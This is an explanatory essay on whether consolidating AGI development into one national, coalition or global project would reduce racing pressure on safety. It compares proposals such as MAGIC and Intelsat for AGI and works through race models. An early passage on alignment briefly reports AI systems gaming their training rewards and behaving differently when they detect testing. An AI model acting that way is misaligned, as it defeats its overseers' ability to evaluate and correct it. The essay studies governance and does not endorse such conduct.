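# A single national or international AGI project as a way to remove racing pressure on safety

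## Why competition makes safety costly, and how a single project is supposed to help

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do. Several companies in the United States and China are competing to build it. A single AGI project would replace that competition with one organisation that carries out all of the most advanced AI development within a country, a group of allied countries or the whole world. Supporters hope for various things from such a project, including better protection against theft and wider sharing of the benefits, but their central argument is that a developer with no close rival could take the time to make the technology safe, time it might not have in a race.

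*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the system must do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues think the step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, since AI systems already help to engineer their successors.

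Developers train these systems rather than writing them line by line. During training, computers process a large body of data and gradually adjust the numbers that make up the model, called the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It has grown so large that frontier development has become nearly synonymous with large computing budgets, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Frontier developers are the few organisations that can train models at or near the limit of current capability.

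Much of the safety problem arises because training shapes what a model does without revealing why. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or society intend. Reinforcement learning, a central training method, strengthens behaviour by rewarding it. Rendall and colleagues explain that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward, and that many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training. Frontier models can also frequently detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes act differently as a result. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, calls the alignment of smarter-than-human systems an open research problem that researchers may not solve in the next few years.

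### Safety as a cost

The time, money or capability used up by work on these problems is the safety cost, sometimes called an alignment tax or safety tax. *Alignment tax*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place, describes two extremes. If the tax is zero, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. If the tax is total, alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no system. The entry puts the real case somewhere in between.

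Making an AI safe can delay it or handicap its performance, a distinction the philosopher Nick Bostrom draws in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Suppose a team needs six months to design and test a way to control its AI after the rest of the system works. In a tight race, a team that does this work may lose its lead to a less careful one. It may also be unable to do the work earlier, because some control mechanisms might depend on details of the finished system. With a handicap, the safe AI is ready on time but runs, say, a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

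Because of this pressure, alignment researchers also want their methods to be competitive. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) asks whether each proposal would yield an aligned system and whether it would be competitive. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a "reasonable lead" could use it without losing that lead, and performance competitive if the finished system could do the jobs people want AGI for. A safe method protects nobody if developers can't use it and stay competitive, because someone else will go ahead with an unsafe one. Hubinger adds that doing nothing would not itself cause a catastrophe but would leave the world no safer than before.

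Whether a safety method is competitive depends partly on the size of that "reasonable lead", since a developer two years ahead can use methods that would make a developer two weeks ahead lose its lead. There are two ways to make safety methods competitive. Researchers can make them less burdensome, ideally to the point where even a developer with no lead would use them. Alternatively, somebody can remove the competitors, so that the leader can use methods that remain burdensome. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, similarly distinguishes between reducing the "alignment tax", the extra burden of making a system safe, and finding ways for developers to bear it. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Alignment tax* entry lists coordination between developers as one way to bear it. A single project is close to the most extreme form of such coordination.

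Racing pressure, the incentive to skip safety work because a rival might finish first, also slows the research that might make safety easier to achieve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that developers in a race spend less time at each level of capability. Researchers then have less time to study systems at that level before stronger ones arrive, so less safety progress is expected at every stage.

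*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) sets out the case for removing the competitors. Finke writes that frontier developers wish, or at least claim to wish, to slow down and spend far more on safety, but cannot because the others would overtake them. A unified project could choose its own balance between development and safety research. In a dialogue during the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace and worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. If they meant it, removing their rivals would let them slow down as they already want to, but if they didn't, a merger would take away their excuse and might change nothing else.

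The idea dates back to at least 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* discussed collaboration in part of a chapter. According to *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's summary, if several projects are close to success and the first will reap most of the reward, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Collaboration should bring more safety, slower progress, less damage from conflict, more sharing of safety ideas and a more equal outcome. Bostrom also considered an international project, which he thought might need almost infeasible security, to the point of near-complete isolation from the world. He proposed a "common good principle", under which superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

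In comments included in the same summary, Miles Brundage doubted that safety and capability trade off as neatly as a simple race model implies. Customers may prefer ethical companies, and if useful AI has to work closely with people over long periods, making it safer may also make it better. Competitors also have a reason to spend something on safety, since the winner has to live with the machine it builds, so racing is more likely to lead to too little safety than to none. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that rivals scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. A merger would remove those benefits along with the competitive pressure.

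### An invented example

Suppose a leading developer must finish a four-month safety programme before it can safely train a much stronger model, and makes no other progress in the meantime. Its nearest domestic rival is two months behind and its nearest foreign rival is nine months behind, and neither would wait for it to finish.

If a developer with a two-month lead runs the four-month safety programme alone, its domestic rival will be two months ahead by the end. A developer that wants to stay in front therefore can't run it. If the government merges all the domestic developers into one project, the nearest rival is the foreign one, nine months behind, and the project can finish the programme with a five-month lead. But if the foreign rival steals the project's weights or speeds up, and the lead falls to three months, the project can't run the programme without ending up a month behind.

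| Situation | Nearest rival | Lead before the programme | Position after four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader alone | Domestic | 2 months | 2 months behind |
| After the domestic merger | Foreign | 9 months | 5 months ahead |
| After theft or a foreign speed-up | Foreign | 3 months | 1 month behind |

The lead *L* is the smallest gap, in months, between the leader and any rival. The leader can run a safety programme that delays it by *c* months and stay ahead only if *c* < *L*. A merger removes some of the gaps, which can increase *L*, but it doesn't change *c*.

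A merger could also change the gaps between the remaining projects, though it's hard to say in which direction. Forethought observes in the 2024 note that pooling computing power could speed the project up. That would lengthen its lead and leave more time to pause later. But bureaucracy and a loss of innovation could slow the project down, and a foreign government might respond with a merger of its own.

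If the project in the example thinks theft is as likely as not, a four-month programme would lose it first place in half of the cases, even though its average lead is six months.

A lasting handicap is harder to deal with than a delay. If the safe system will always be slower than an unsafe one, any finite lead eventually runs out, so the lead is only useful for reaching a permanent solution. Bostrom suggests that the frontrunner could use the time to find a control method without the handicap, or to establish enough global coordination to keep the more efficient but less desirable systems from taking over.

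### Three conditions

The example assumes most of what a real project would have to achieve. For consolidation to deliver safety, the project must have no close rival, it must use its lead to work on safety, and the people who control it must not abuse it.

A developer has no close rival only if its lead is longer than *c*, the delay that safety work adds, and real leads are short. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A four-month safety programme would use up more than half of the average gap and all of the smallest. Rivals need not be governments, either. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. Any holdout,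 meaning a state, company or group that stays outside the project and keeps developing frontier AI, could bring back the pressure to race. Nobody knows how large *c* is, and a nine-month lead would be too short if alignment took three years.

A merger like the one in the example makes it easier for a project to be careful, but even with a comfortable lead, its leaders might choose not to be. Hastings-Woodhouse expects a government-led American project would probably aim to reach AGI before the country's adversaries, and argues that its leaders must be able to give up that goal if the evidence shows they cannot reach it safely. This may be difficult for a project created because of the race. Forethought notes that a government that centralises to beat China could find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead. Teams inside the project might also race each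 other.

Bostrom distinguishes the control problem, how to make AI do what its designers intend, from the political problem, how to ensure that whoever holds such AI uses it for the common good. Solving the control problem doesn't solve the political one, and could make it more urgent, since a dictator could use a perfectly obedient superintelligence as well as anyone else could. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. A person, faction, company or state could try to capture the project, meaning gain control of it and use it for their own ends.

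These conditions conflict, because a longer lead gives the project more room for safety but leaves fewer outsiders able to resist it. Forethought's 2024 note concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralising Western development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. That judgement depends partly on how likely one thinks misaligned AI is to cause disaster. The note puts the chance below 10 percent, lower than many others do, and acknowledges that a higher figure could reverse its conclusion.

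### National, coalition and global projects

How achievable each condition is depends on who belongs to the project. A national project, run by one government, removes domestic rivals but leaves foreign ones in place, as the merger in the example does.

A coalition project, run by a group of allied governments, would remove few rivals beyond those a purely American project would remove. By Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, so America's allies have no leading developer to bring in. They can contribute money, talent and control over parts of the chip supply chain, which might lengthen the project's lead. They would also act as a check on the strongest member. Largely for these reasons, Forethought's 2026 note tentatively prefers a coalition of democracies that includes the United States to a purely American project, though it acknowledges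 that involving more governments means more bureaucracy and more places where secrets could leak.

Only a global project, open to all major powers, could make the nearest foreign rival a member. It is also the hardest kind to set up. Finke thinks it would need perhaps unprecedented coordination between states, and notes that a successful project could become powerful relative to any single signatory, which gives each government a reason to hesitate.

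Joining a shared project doesn't take anyone out of the race unless the project is exclusive, meaning that nobody else may train frontier models. A shared research centre has no such rule. Governments pool money, scientists and computers, and everyone remains free to carry on elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues list the two policies separately, with a joint AI "megaproject" as a way to allocate computing power and limits on other people's training runs under enforcement. In the example, a shared centre would leave the domestic rival two months behind the leader, just as before. It could still help if its researchers found a way to cut the safety programme from four months to one, but this would reduce the delay caused by safety work without removing the competition.

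## What the proposals specify: national, coalition and global designs

Most people who call for a single AGI project don't specify its design. A few have set out who would join, who would vote and where the computers would be. Those details determine whether the project would have a lead over its rivals, and whether anyone inside it could insist on using that lead for safety.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a national project in "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a global treaty organisation that would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, provides the most detailed coalition design, "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network.

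| | The Project | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States, with close allies | Any state that signs the treaty | Nine founding democracies; others can buy in |
| Exclusivity | American labs merge, more or less voluntarily | Nobody else may train above about 10²⁴ operations | Members need approval to train above 10²⁷ operations |
| Who builds | A joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government | The consortium's own researchers | One or more companies under contract |
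| Who decides | The US government | No voting rules given | Member states, in proportion to equity |
| Who holds the weights | A secure American site | The consortium's isolated facility | The founders, each with an encrypted part |
| What outsiders get | Peaceful uses, in return for not competing | Little, unless they sign | Cheap access, trade, equity and promises about sovereignty, if they stop frontier training |
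| How the project spends its lead | Extra alignment work, if the government chooses | No stronger model until the present one is provably safe | Pauses, perhaps of a few months at a time |

### National projects

Aschenbrenner's account was as much a forecast as a proposal. He expected the American government to step in by 2027 or 2028, once officials understood what the companies were building. The labs, the cloud providers and the government would form a joint venture similar to defence contracting, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Close democratic allies could take part, while a wider group of countries would share in the peaceful uses if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves.

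Aschenbrenner's safety argument is that if the United States led by a year or two instead of a month or two, it could give up some of that lead for alignment work when AI systems begin to speed up AI research. But no rule would require this, and nobody outside the American government could insist on it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the plan among those that "race ahead while slowing opponents". The label seems fair, since China stays in the race and the project exists to beat it.

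In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse. The commission defined AGI as systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Congress would fund multiyear contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest procurement priority. The commission attached no safety condition. It also did not ask the companies to merge or to stop training their own models, so they would keep racing each other, with more money to go faster.

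Neither text describes the institutions a national project would need to use its lead well. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a risk monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks, to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each development checkpoint. A geopolitics division would track adversaries' progress and prepare responses to stolen weights, the discovery of an unacceptable risk or an attempt by insiders to seize power. Another group would work on ways to verify an international agreement, so that the government could take an alternative to racing if one became available. All three groups would answer to the same government, so they could inform a decision to slow down but not compel one.

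### MAGIC

MAGIC is the most exclusive of these designs. Its members would outlaw every training run above a set size outside the consortium and require cloud-computing companies to refuse such runs in member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations in 2023. That is low by later standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many. Development of narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, could continue as before.

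Researchers in the consortium would work in separate compartments on a network cut off from the internet, under background checks and lifestyle monitoring. They could go to prison for leaking, and non-compete clauses would bar them from similar work after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral host such as Singapore. They admit that centralising safety research could slow it down, because many groups trying different things would probably learn faster. As a fallback, they propose up to about ten coordinated labs with independent scientific direction, which would sacrifice some security and could bring back a little of the competition.

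MAGIC's safety rule is the strictest of the three. Researchers would begin with the largest existing models, which in 2023 meant systems at the level of GPT-4, and look for designs whose behaviour they could interpret and bound. They would then try to build a system that was no more capable than existing ones but provably safe, and would move to a slightly more capable one only after that succeeded. If the proof failed, MAGIC would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. Nobody knows how long that wait would be, so a company with a close rival could never promise it, but MAGIC could if the ban held everywhere else.

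The United States and China might champion the consortium, but every country could join. To protect secrets, Hausenloy and colleagues would have many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced work. Most members would therefore give up developing frontier AI in exchange for a share of the results, without seeing the research. The first results would be scientific, on the model of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, since scientific knowledge costs almost nothing to share. The harder question of how to divide the profits from general-purpose systems would come later. The proposal contains no voting rules, which is a serious gap because a state would have to surrender its right to develop frontier AI without knowing who could overrule it.

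Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's three designers, returned to the idea twice. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper written with Akash Wasil, pairs the consortium with a global cap on training compute and also makes it responsible for preventing illegal development elsewhere. *A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by Miotti's organisation ControlAI, puts more weight on the ban. It starts with national laws meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It then sets up international institutions, including a joint laboratory called GUARD, before turning to the scientific foundations for powerful AI under human control.

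### Should the project be exempt from the ban?

An exemption for one international laboratory is hard to reconcile with the reason for having a ban. The cap on training exists because nobody knows how to make AI above a certain level safe. Scher and colleagues include "regulators or an international standards body" among those who don't know how to align advanced AI. A system that escapes control does the same damage whoever trained it. If the cap is so low that exceeding it is harmless, governments will want to exceed it for their own projects, and if it marks a real danger, the international laboratory should respect it too. A ban that applies to everyone is also easier to defend politically than one that exempts a chosen group.

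MAGIC's staged rule offers a reply to the objection that the exemption permits what the ban forbids. The danger of a training run depends partly on what its developers do before and during it, and a consortium without rivals could pause for years. On this view, the exemption permits a different, slower activity that only a monopolist could carry out.

This works only if the consortium keeps to its rule, which is demanding. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for the safer designs they have in mind. They also warn that a technique for getting more capability out of a small, well-understood system could, if it leaked, make the largest existing systems much more powerful. Finke observes that many people in AI development treat provably safe AI as intractable. If they are right and MAGIC follows its rule, it will never build anything stronger than what already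 exists, and exempting its laboratory will have much the same effect as an absolute ban. The two would differ if researchers had encouraging evidence that fell short of proof, because a consortium with expensive computers and impatient members might then decide the evidence was sufficient.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, combines an international joint laboratory with a conditional ban. Only the laboratory could develop and run very high-risk AI. Nobody, including the laboratory, could develop or run AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed. In practice, somebody would have to place each system in the right risk tier before training it, which would be difficult because models often have abilities that their developers didn't expect.

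Miotti's public position has moved towards an absolute ban. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence (with Andrea Miotti)* (2026) recorded the argument for one in February. In June, Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) called an international prohibition "the only solution", on the grounds that no technical way of controlling vastly smarter systems was in sight. The essay does not include a joint project. In September, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

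In 2023 the joint laboratory was the centrepiece, but by mid-2026 Miotti was making the case without it. This is not necessarily a retraction of the consortium, since MAGIC and *A Narrow Path* both include a ban, and a ban on superintelligence leaves room for a joint laboratory that studies weaker systems.

### A halt first, a joint project later

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would put the joint project last. Their draft treaty begins with a halt led by the United States and China, the initial members of its executive council. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be housed in a monitored facility. The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms cut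 the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third each year, so a cap on computing power alone would soon let dangerous systems through.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) is far less generous to outsiders than MacAskill's plan, although the coalition might offer them security and access to AI for permitted uses. It lists sanctions and asset restrictions and, if other methods fail, narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence.

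The halt would last until the danger had passed, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues don't settle the conditions for lifting it, but suggest that they may include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored AI project that "proceeds with due caution". This order has an advantage over MAGIC's. Nobody builds the stronger system until there is some evidence that people can control it, and by then the ban has been tested for years, whereas a project that opened on the first day would rely on an untested ban.

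The same authors roughly estimate how much time partial versions would provide. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without restraining anyone else, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years. By that estimate, a joint American and Chinese project could run a safety programme of a year or more, even with weak enforcement elsewhere, whereas a purely American one would struggle to fit in six months of safety work. These estimates are for catching up with today's frontier, though, and a project that shared its results or lost control of its model weights would have less time.

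Finke is lukewarm about using the joint project as an exit condition for the treaty. The condition would be easy to verify, since everyone could see whether the project existed. It would be a less accurate guide to whether the danger had passed, because creating an organisation makes it possible to spend enough on alignment but doesn't solve it. The project would still have to decide when it is safe to go further, as the treaty's members did, though without competitors. The condition also creates a hold-up problem. If the treaty can't end until a particular state joins the project, that state can keep the restrictions in force by staying out, or demand major concessions for joining.

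Finke instead recommends a five-year agreement under which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions by the deadline, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any state could withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Four months is about the fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre, so the notice period is meant to let signatories stay ahead of an outsider who suddenly acquires the chips. The right to withdraw also leaves some racing pressure in place, because each member has to plan for the others leaving.

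### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill starts from what the US government might accept. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) centers on the idea that most of the benefit of an international project would come from giving other countries influence over a small number of decisions and letting the United States run the rest.

The founders would be the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries important to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan is more important to that supply than any of those four, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. China could join later as an ordinary member, as could other governments and very large companies. Forethought acknowledges that this founding group is unrepresentative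 and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give anyone besides the United States a say.

This design is less exclusive than MAGIC. Members could still train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations (about 250 times the training compute of DeepSeek-R1) if the project approved and inspectors could verify that the model wasn't gaining a meaningful ability to automate AI research. The aim is to monopolise the capability that could set off a runaway acceleration while leaving companies free to build other things. The Forethought series argues that this would reduce the incentive to race and help win over industry. The design depends on being able to train a model that is very good at, say, forecasting or medicine but poor at AI research, and nobody has shown that this is possible at the frontier.

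The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts in exchange for a lead so large that the project could stop and start at will. The time in which this is feasible may be short, since on current trends the largest training run would cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and any group of governments would struggle to pay for one ten times that size.

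Countries that stayed outside but verifiably stopped frontier training would be in good standing and would get cheap, restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty, and some of the equity. A country that kept training frontier models, or launched cyberattacks on members, would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill wants outsiders to be better off cooperating than stealing the weights or cutting corners to catch up.

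The United States might agree to such an arrangement because it would share the costs, gain foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Other countries could also apply pressure by withholding chipmaking equipment or threatening to sell it to China, or by starting a rival programme and threatening to race faster with fewer precautions. That last threat relies on the same danger the project is meant to remove. MacAskill thinks such threats would become credible only if leaders believed that AI was about to improve explosively. He considers it less likely that they will believe this, but thinks governments would be more likely to create the project if they did.

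### The votes

Votes would be allocated by share of equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would hold a total of 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would be for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only the countries among these buyers could vote.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block any of them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

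Suppose for now that every share carries a vote and that the eight smaller founders split their 15% evenly, at 1.875 points each. The United States would need another 14.67 points to reach two thirds. If all eight voted with it, the total would be 67%, a third of a point more than required. If one dissented, the total would fall to 65.1% and the United States would need about 1.5 points from the other shareholders. If three dissented, the most that the founders' test allows, it would need about 5.3.

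| Who acts together | Share of votes | Ordinary decisions | Major decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | 52% | Passes and blocks | Blocks, cannot pass |
| Three other founders | 5.6% | No power | Cannot block |
| Four other founders | 7.5% | No power | Block |
| Everyone except the founders | 33% | No power | Cannot block |

Four small founders could therefore block a major decision with 7.5% of the votes, while all the non-founders together, with 33%, would fall a third of a percentage point short of a veto. China would have no veto even if it bought every share on sale, which makes the invitation to join less attractive than it looks.

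These results depend on how the project counts shares that don't vote. Let *n* be the percentage of equity that carries no vote, because companies own it or because nobody has bought it yet. If the project leaves those shares out of the count, the American share of the vote is 52 / (100 − *n*), which reaches two thirds when *n* is 22. If the whole 23% is unsold on the first day, or companies later own all of it, the United States would have 67.5% of the vote and could pass the test of votes by itself.

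The opposite problem arises if the two-thirds threshold applies to all equity but neither the 23% nor the 10% reserved for countries in good standing carries votes. Only the founders' 67% could then count toward the 66.67% needed, so any founder with more than a third of a percentage point would have a veto. The reserved shares may well carry no votes, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only.

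The founders' test would hold under either method, so it is the more important of the two safeguards. The main proposal includes it, but the draft treaty at the end of the same Forethought note requires only two thirds of the votes. If negotiators adopted that text unchanged and left non-voting shares out of the count, the United States could start with the power to amend the treaty on its own. The omission looks like an oversight in a document that MacAskill describes as work in progress, but it shows how much of the international control depends on one clause.

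### Weights, kill switches and the power to pause

The list of major decisions covers the choice of contractor, the basic principles that the AI follows, the deployment of a model and the release of its weights. It also covers who is in good standing, how to enforce the rules and any change to the treaty. It doesn't include starting or pausing a training run. A founder who wanted to stop the project for three months to study a worrying result would need a simple majority, which requires US support. The main exception is a scaling policy, a set of commitments about which safety measures must be in place before development continues, which members would adopt by a two-thirds vote. A policy with clear stopping points would bind the project, but a vague one would leave the United States with almost as much control over whether to use the project's lead for safety as it has in Aschenbrenner's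 design.

The other founders would have two physical safeguards. The first is that the project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock the model unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Cryptographers can already split a decryption key into nine pieces so that any six rebuild it and any five reveal nothing. Because this test counts countries and not shares, four small founders could keep the model locked against the wishes of the United States. Six of them could in principle unlock it without American consent, though deploying it would still take a vote.

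Dividing the weights protects a model in storage but not one in use, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. MacAskill therefore also proposes kill switches at the data centres, accessible to the leaders of every founding country. Both measures guard against the United States taking over the data centres once AGI exists.

A kill switch could also enforce a pause. If each founder could use it alone, any one of the nine governments could halt training, and training could resume only if none of them used the switch. This would favor caution in a way the voting rules don't. But the tool would be crude, since a government might also use it over a trade dispute, and each use could lead other members to leave. The draft treaty mentions neither the switches nor the divided weights, so much would depend on what negotiators added. Even if the treaty included these devices,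 they might not work against a determined host government.

MacAskill's proposed arrangement is explicitly interim, and members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. That avoids making the 52% American share permanent, but members would be renegotiating at a time when whoever controlled the project might have little need to negotiate.

### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

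Politicians and researchers often call for a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but they use the phrase to mean at least three different things.

Some proposals call for an exclusive developer. Hausenloy and colleagues, who propose a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), cite CERN as a precedent for controlling a technology by concentrating its equipment in one place. The comparison is loose, since CERN's members never outlawed particle accelerators elsewhere, and MAGIC would need a ban on outside development to remove competition.

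Others use "CERN for AI" to mean shared computing. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the phrase in February 2025 for a plan to finance very large computing centres that European scientists and companies could use. This kind of project has little to do with reducing racing pressure and might increase it, because it is meant to help more developers reach the frontier. The MAGIC proposal mentions a more restricted version, a "compute bank" that would let outside researchers use the consortium's computers remotely while staff monitored their work.

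In the third meaning, the project is a laboratory for safety research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, describes an "AI Safety Project" like CERN or the fusion experiment ITER, which would give leading safety researchers large amounts of computing power and access to the companies' models. It would try to make safety easier for every developer to achieve, without trying to end the race between them. The companies would have to let the laboratory examine their most valuable secrets, and the laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the developers who most need them.

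### Centralising less

Governments could also merge only part of model development. Developers usually build a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a very large dataset, and in post-training, developers use methods such as reinforcement learning to turn it into a useful assistant or agent. A joint project could do all the frontier pre-training and license the resulting models to competing companies, which would do the post-training.

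Such a project would control the pace of the largest pre-training runs, and could hold back the next base model until researchers understood the current one. Several companies would still compete for customers and scrutinise each other's work, so no single organisation would control every powerful system. But the companies would keep racing in post-training, which has become more important. Scher and colleagues cite OpenAI's reasoning models, which gain ability by computing for longer before they answer, as an early sign that progress may depend less on larger training runs. The project would also have to decide whether to give the companies its model weights. If it did, the weights could also be stolen from any licensee. If it kept them on its own computers, it could monitor and stop the companies' post-training, and the arrangement would be close to a full merger.

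Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes leaving AGI development to one or more corporations, under a framework set by their host government. The corporations would have stronger governance, and people and states around the world could buy their shares. Protection against expropriation would reassure foreign shareholders that the host government wouldn't seize the company once it succeeded. Bostrom argues that this model is more practical than one based on the Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI is close, because it builds on existing companies and laws.

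Like MacAskill's design, it gives foreigners a financial stake, but it doesn't require the companies to merge or governments to ban their rivals. It would affect racing mainly through ownership. A country that owned part of the leading company would lose less if that company won, so it would have less reason to rush to build its own competitor. But governments aren't racing only for money, and a dividend wouldn't compensate a state that feared the military power of the winner's host country. If several companies remained, they would also still be racing each other, and only the host government's rules could make them all wait.

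## Game-theoretic models and experiments on races

Every design for a single project assumes that developers with fewer rivals would be more careful. Several researchers have built formal models that show when this is true, and a few have had people or language models play simplified races. The formal models mostly support consolidation, but in two of them most of the benefit comes from removing the last rival, which a national project would leave in place.

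### A close rival limits the leader's safety

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no chance of disaster). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

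A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e*, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, runs from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can let it win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up. Or it can overtake. Because it is less capable by *D*, it would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, and since its AI would then work with about that probability, *s* − *D* is also what overtaking is worth. Overtaking pays if

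*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

So the leader can maintain a safety level of at most *D*/*e*, or full safety if *D*/*e* is 1 or more. This matches the paper's formula.

If the lead is 0.2 and *e* is 1, the leader can maintain safety of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* is 0.5, the leader can maintain safety of 0.4, and the chance falls to 60%. The runner-up then gets the same payoff from letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2) as from overtaking (0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2), so it has no reason to cut corners further.

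More teams make the race riskier because they tend to bring the runner-up closer to the leader. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. With *n* teams, the average gap between the top two is *μ*/(*n* + 1). When *μ* is no larger than *e*, the average risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)). The table sets *μ* to 1. In the right-hand column, the lead is sometimes large enough for full safety, so that column requires a slightly longer formula from the same paper.

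| Teams | Risk of disaster, *e* = 1 | Risk of disaster, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | 91% | 82% |

The formulas apply only when there is a runner-up, so the row for one team has to come directly from the payoffs. A lone team wins whatever level of safety it chooses, so its payoff is *s*, and it does best by setting *s* to 1.

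Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. But the benefit depends on how far the merging goes. When enmity (*e*) is 1, going from five teams to two lowers the risk from 83% to 67%, and merging the last two eliminates the remaining risk. A merger could also change enmity. If five companies with enmity of 0.5 combined into two national projects that each regarded the other's victory as a disaster, enmity would rise to 1 and the risk would stay at 67%.

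### What the lone team has to want

The zero in the table depends on the assumptions that a team can achieve complete safety and that a lone team would choose to. If the best available methods reached a safety level of only 0.9, a project with no rivals would still have a 10% chance of disaster, and waiting would help only if it led to better methods. In the model, delay also has no downside. A lone project whose leaders wanted AGI before the next election, or thought the danger was exaggerated, might stop well short of full safety.

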